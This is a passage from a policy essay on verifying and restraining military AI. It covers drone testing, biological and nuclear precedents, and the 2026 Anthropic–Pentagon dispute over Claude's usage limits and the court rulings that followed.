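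*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing secrets. But to verify limits on weapons, inspectors need to visit the sensitive sites themselves.

The same paper places particular value on whistleblowers and interviews, the verification methods that apply best to weapons. Two or three people might be enough to hide an autonomous setting, but an invented test programme is harder to conceal because range crews, soldiers and analysts would all know that the trials had never taken place. A state could still intimidate them, and Baker and colleagues warn that the method depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

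Checks on data centres could also cover the large language models that armies now use in decision support, because companies train those models on thousands of chips. Inspectors might confirm that a new model had passed agreed tests before anyone deployed it widely, but they would not learn how carefully a targeting cell checked the model's answers.

### Reassuring a state that waits

Baker and colleagues argue that effective checks would make countries more confident that adversaries won't exploit their caution by cutting corners. For example, the defence minister who cut ten months of trials to two might have learned from observers at the rival's test range that the rival had barely started its own trials.

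The check would not have to be very good. In the two-state example where fear drives the decision, a state should field early only if it puts the chance that its rival will do so above one in three. Suppose the minister starts at 50%, and an agreed check catches 60% of states that are about to field early and never accuses an honest one. If the check finds nothing, the minister's estimate should fall to:

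(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

That estimate is low enough for the minister to keep the full ten months of trials. A check that caught only 40% of violators would leave the estimate at 38%, and the minister would still cut the trials. False alarms would also do harm, because a state that wrongly believed its rival was cheating would rush its own drone into service. The two governments would need a way to discuss a suspicious finding before either acted on it.

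A verification measure can protect testing time only if it works before the rival fields its weapon. Sealed records of attacks come too late, so observed trials and hashes of tested software would matter more, but they have had less attention. Mittelsteadt mentions rules on how thorough testing must be as one option for a treaty, but leaves them for others to study.

Inspectors may also lose their access during a war, when it is most valuable. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors resume visits under New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. If inspections of drone trials ended the same way, each government would again have to guess about its rival's next software update, though it would keep the results of the trials it had already finished.

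## Unilateral restraint by states and companies

Unilateral restraint is a decision to give up or delay a weapon, or one use of it, without requiring anyone else to do the same. A government can do this even when it can't check what its rivals are doing. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of autonomous weapons, though no treaty obliges the United States to do this.

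A state or company may hold back to avoid accidents of its own, to set an example or to reassure a rival. An army that keeps its tank-hunting drone in trials for the full ten months avoids some accidents whatever anyone else does. Its decision succeeds as an example only if other armies follow it, and it reassures a rival only if the rival's planners believe the trials are real. Waiting can therefore be the right decision even if it influences no one else.

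### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

The United States gave up biological weapons that probably worked. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could infect people over a very large area. But the weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. American research might also have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore lost little by giving the weapons up, and may have become safer.

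On the same day, Nixon backed a British proposal for a treaty, which most other states later joined. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and now has more than 180 parties.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Nixon had destroyed the American weapons, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet side had not believed him and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better.

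The 1991 Gulf War tested the US renunciation of biological weapons, because Iraq had bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents. The United States vaccinated some of its troops and threatened severe retaliation, but did not resume making its own biological weapons. Restraint was fairly easy for a country with such superior forces. But an army whose drones stop working when the enemy jams their radio link may have no equally good alternative to letting them choose targets themselves.

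### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in Lima in November 2024. Neither leader accepted inspections, so in practice each country is restraining itself. Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and accounts differ on how much of it is automatic.

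States have given up little by making these pledges so far. A state with missile submarines that can survive a first strike doesn't have to respond to an attack within minutes, and no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. In the two-state illustration, the possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance of failure outweighs almost any gain in speed, so states would have reason to keep this rule even if their rivals did not.

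Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, showed the value of human judgment on 26 September 1983, when he correctly judged that a satellite system's warning of five American missiles was a false alarm.

Leaders can keep the final decision and still depend on software for all their information about an attack. If an AI system indicates that missiles are incoming and recommends a response, a president with a few minutes to decide may have little basis for disagreeing. The 2022 statement partly addresses this problem because it also includes a pledge of human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision. These governments' pledges remain untested because no publicly known crisis has yet put any of them under pressure to automate a launch.

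### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in place, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

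That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that abandoning its limits on these uses would contradict its values.

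The limits allowed much military work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They also did not prevent Claude's use in the Iran war, where Central Command said people made the final decisions on targets.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the prohibited uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But a spokesman's statement doesn't bind the department, and Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select their own targets. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out a use in advance.

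### The supply-chain designation

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later noted that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

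Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. The Pentagon had up to six months to replace Claude, and the military was still using it when American strikes on Iran began on 28 February.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

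Other suppliers were ready to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight AI companies for its most highly classified networks.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

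| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court in California | Struck down one designation and the wider ban on business with contractors |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

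The war influenced the April decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A company that wants a court to protect its limits may therefore have a better chance in peacetime.

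In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no basis for expecting sabotage from a company that had stated its terms openly. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

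The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates a product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

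ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions, because the two laws are worded differently. But the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for other work.

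Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Michael told CNBC on the same day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits described in Lin's order, and he did not explain the difference.

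### NSPM-11's clause on vendors

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. The White House told national security agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors.

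An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for reasons such as testing or an urgent operation, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense read the clause as aimed at Anthropic, which the memorandum doesn't name, and the exception as a way for the National Security Agency to keep using another of the company's models, Claude Mythos.

The rule against unapproved changes would help testers, because a supplier could not quietly alter a model after its trials.

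The effect on contract terms is less clear. Writing "not for autonomous weapons" into a contract gives a supplier no technical means of stopping the Pentagon. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the clause as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. On that reading, a company that insists its model is unready for some task risks losing all its national security work. Its engineers may still report the faults, but its managers would have a reason to state them less firmly.

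### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Elected governments answer to voters, legislatures and courts for how they use force, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to plan operations around eight sets of rules that no legislature had passed. Companies could also change those rules during a war. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer with missiles approaching can't wait for a company's reply. A company's veto would be just as undemocratic if the company used it for worse reasons, such as to please a foreign customer.

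Anthropic accepts that the military makes operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. It argues that a developer may decline to sell a product for work the product can't do. A parachute maker who won't approve jumps below a certain height isn't taking command of the paratroopers. Developers have often seen failures that their customers have not, and a forced sale would make them supply a weapon they expect to kill the wrong people. Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon signed the contract and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Several former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company.

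Both arguments are sound within limits. The government is right that a supplier should not approve individual operations or be able to interfere with a system that soldiers already rely on. That does not mean a company must sell its model for every lawful purpose. The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate, so a use can be lawful even if the model is unreliable at it.

The developer's argument is strongest when its limit is general, agreed in advance and supported by tests. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons fits this description better than its limit on surveillance, which relied more on the company's view of the law and of democracy. A company may also refuse to sell for such reasons, but its engineers have no special authority on law or democracy. The government can buy elsewhere if one of many suppliers refuses, but a refusal by the only AI company on a classified network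 comes close to a veto.

The Pentagon could check Claude's reliability for itself. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, partly by comparing its answers with those of people. The quality of these evaluations is uncertain because the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks, but they could have included a trial of Claude choosing targets on a range. Both sides could then have argued about the results rather than about trust.

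Anthropic kept its limits despite the costs. It says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived the same treatment.

Anthropic's restraint has had little visible success as an example to others. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. After leaving Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. One supplier's restraint can keep its own model out of a weapon, but it can't ensure that the replacement has passed more tests.

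### When restraint helps a rival

If one army waits and its rival does not, the rival gets the weapon first. The usual reply is that an army loses little by holding back a weapon that would have failed. An example with invented numbers shows when each argument is right.

Suppose the tank-hunting drone is worth 100 to an army in a war if it works and −50 if it fails. After ten months of trials and repairs, it will have a 90% chance of working, which makes it worth 85 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50). If the army fields the drone now, the improvements stop.

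| Chance that the untested drone works | Loss from waiting if war comes during the trials | Gain from waiting if war comes later |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0 | 85 |
| One in two | 25 | 60 |
| Four in five | 70 | 15 |

The reply is completely right in the first row, because the untested drone would do as much harm as good. In the second, the army should wait unless war during the trials is more than 2.4 times as likely as war after them, which is rare in calm years but possible in an acute crisis. If the drone already works four times in five, waiting is worthwhile only if war after the trials is more than about 4.7 times as likely as war during them. The objection to restraint is therefore strongest when war is close and the weapon is nearly ready.

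The army doesn't know at first which row describes its drone, but it can find out quickly. It can run 20 trials in one day, in which a drone that works a third of the time should succeed about seven times and one that works four-fifths of the time about 16 times. A minister worried about a rival can therefore order a few days of trials before deciding whether to skip the rest.

Counting harm to civilians changes the result. If the owner set the loss from each failure at 400 because the drone might attack an ambulance, even the drone that works four times in five would be worth nothing on average.

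Permanent restraint is harder to justify than a delay, because a rival may eventually build a version that works. The United States could permanently give up biological weapons because it had other ways to deter an attack. A ship facing fifty missiles has no alternative to automatic defence, so a navy that gave up automatic defence would give its enemy an advantage.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is closer to a delay than a permanent ban, because Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough. The refusal would help China only if Claude were reliable enough and no other American model were. If Amodei is right that no current model is good enough, the Pentagon loses little by going without Claude for these weapons, and if another company's model is good enough, the Pentagon can buy it. No public test shows how often Claude, or any of the models replacing it, would choose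 the wrong target.
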